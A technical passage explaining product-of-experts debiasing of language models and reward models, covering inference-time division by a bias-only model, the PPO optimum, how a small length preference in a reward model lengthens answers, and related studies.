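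Instead of using a product only in training, a developer could combine two models while one of them is writing. A language model writes by assigning a probability p(w) to every possible next word w and picking one. To counteract a bias, one could divide by the probabilities b(w) from a model that relies on the biased feature:

p′(w) ∝ p(w) / b(w)^α.

With α = 1, this is the quotient that training with the product pushes the main model towards. Computing it directly requires no retraining and lets α change at any time, but both models have to run for every word.

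Dividing the main model's probability p by the biased model's probability b is riskier with thousands of words than with three labels. Suppose a sensible word has p = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and an absurd one has p = 0.001 and b = 0.00001. With α = 1, the quotients are 1.25 and 100, so the absurd word gets the higher score. Restricting the choice to words with a reasonably high p would avoid this. A preference for long answers is also difficult to correct word by word, because length is a property of the whole answer.

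Reinforcement learning with a reward model does involve a product over whole answers. In PPO, Shen and colleagues maximise the reward minus β times the log of the ratio between the new model's probability for an answer and the starting model's. For this objective, the best possible model is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model, x the prompt and y the answer. Leaving out the bias-only reward s removes a factor of e^(s/β) from this product.

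Dividing r by a small β magnifies any length preference that remains in it. Shen and colleagues use β = 0.05. Suppose the reward model still prefers the longer of two equally good answers with a probability of 52%, which is odds of 1.083. In the optimal model, the odds of writing the longer answer are 1.083²⁰ times those in the starting model, or about five times as high. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and Shen and colleagues also normalise and clip the rewards. Even so, the calculation shows how a bias too small to affect accuracy on pairs can lengthen answers noticeably.

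### Several biases, and the cost of a second model

Length is rarely the only bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures biases related to word overlap and the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers. A product can include a separate reward for each bias, but longer answers usually have more paragraphs, so the length and paragraph rewards would partly count the same effect twice.

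Researchers also don't know all the biases in advance. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's preferences and selects those that cite features that seem unrelated to quality. It then rewrites rejected answers to include the suspected feature and fine-tunes the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. These features could also be the input to a bias-only model, much as *UNMASK* uses its verified rules for NLI.

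The size of the second model depends on what it has to learn. A model that uses only length needs just a few parameters, and even the 560-million-parameter expert adds only 8% to the size of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The need for a new training run and the preference data is a greater obstacle to using a product of experts. Editing or projection can instead correct a finished reward model if its weights are available. For a general language model, the shortcut may also come from pre-training data that nobody outside the developer has seen, so a bias-only model trained on the fine-tuning data could miss it.

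No published study appears to have tested product-of-experts debiasing on a current frontier model, although developers may have done so privately. The direct tests by Shen and colleagues and by Li and colleagues used reward models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and covered only length bias. On NLI, Cheng and Amiri found no gain on HANS when they used the product of experts with GPT-2, a much smaller generative model.
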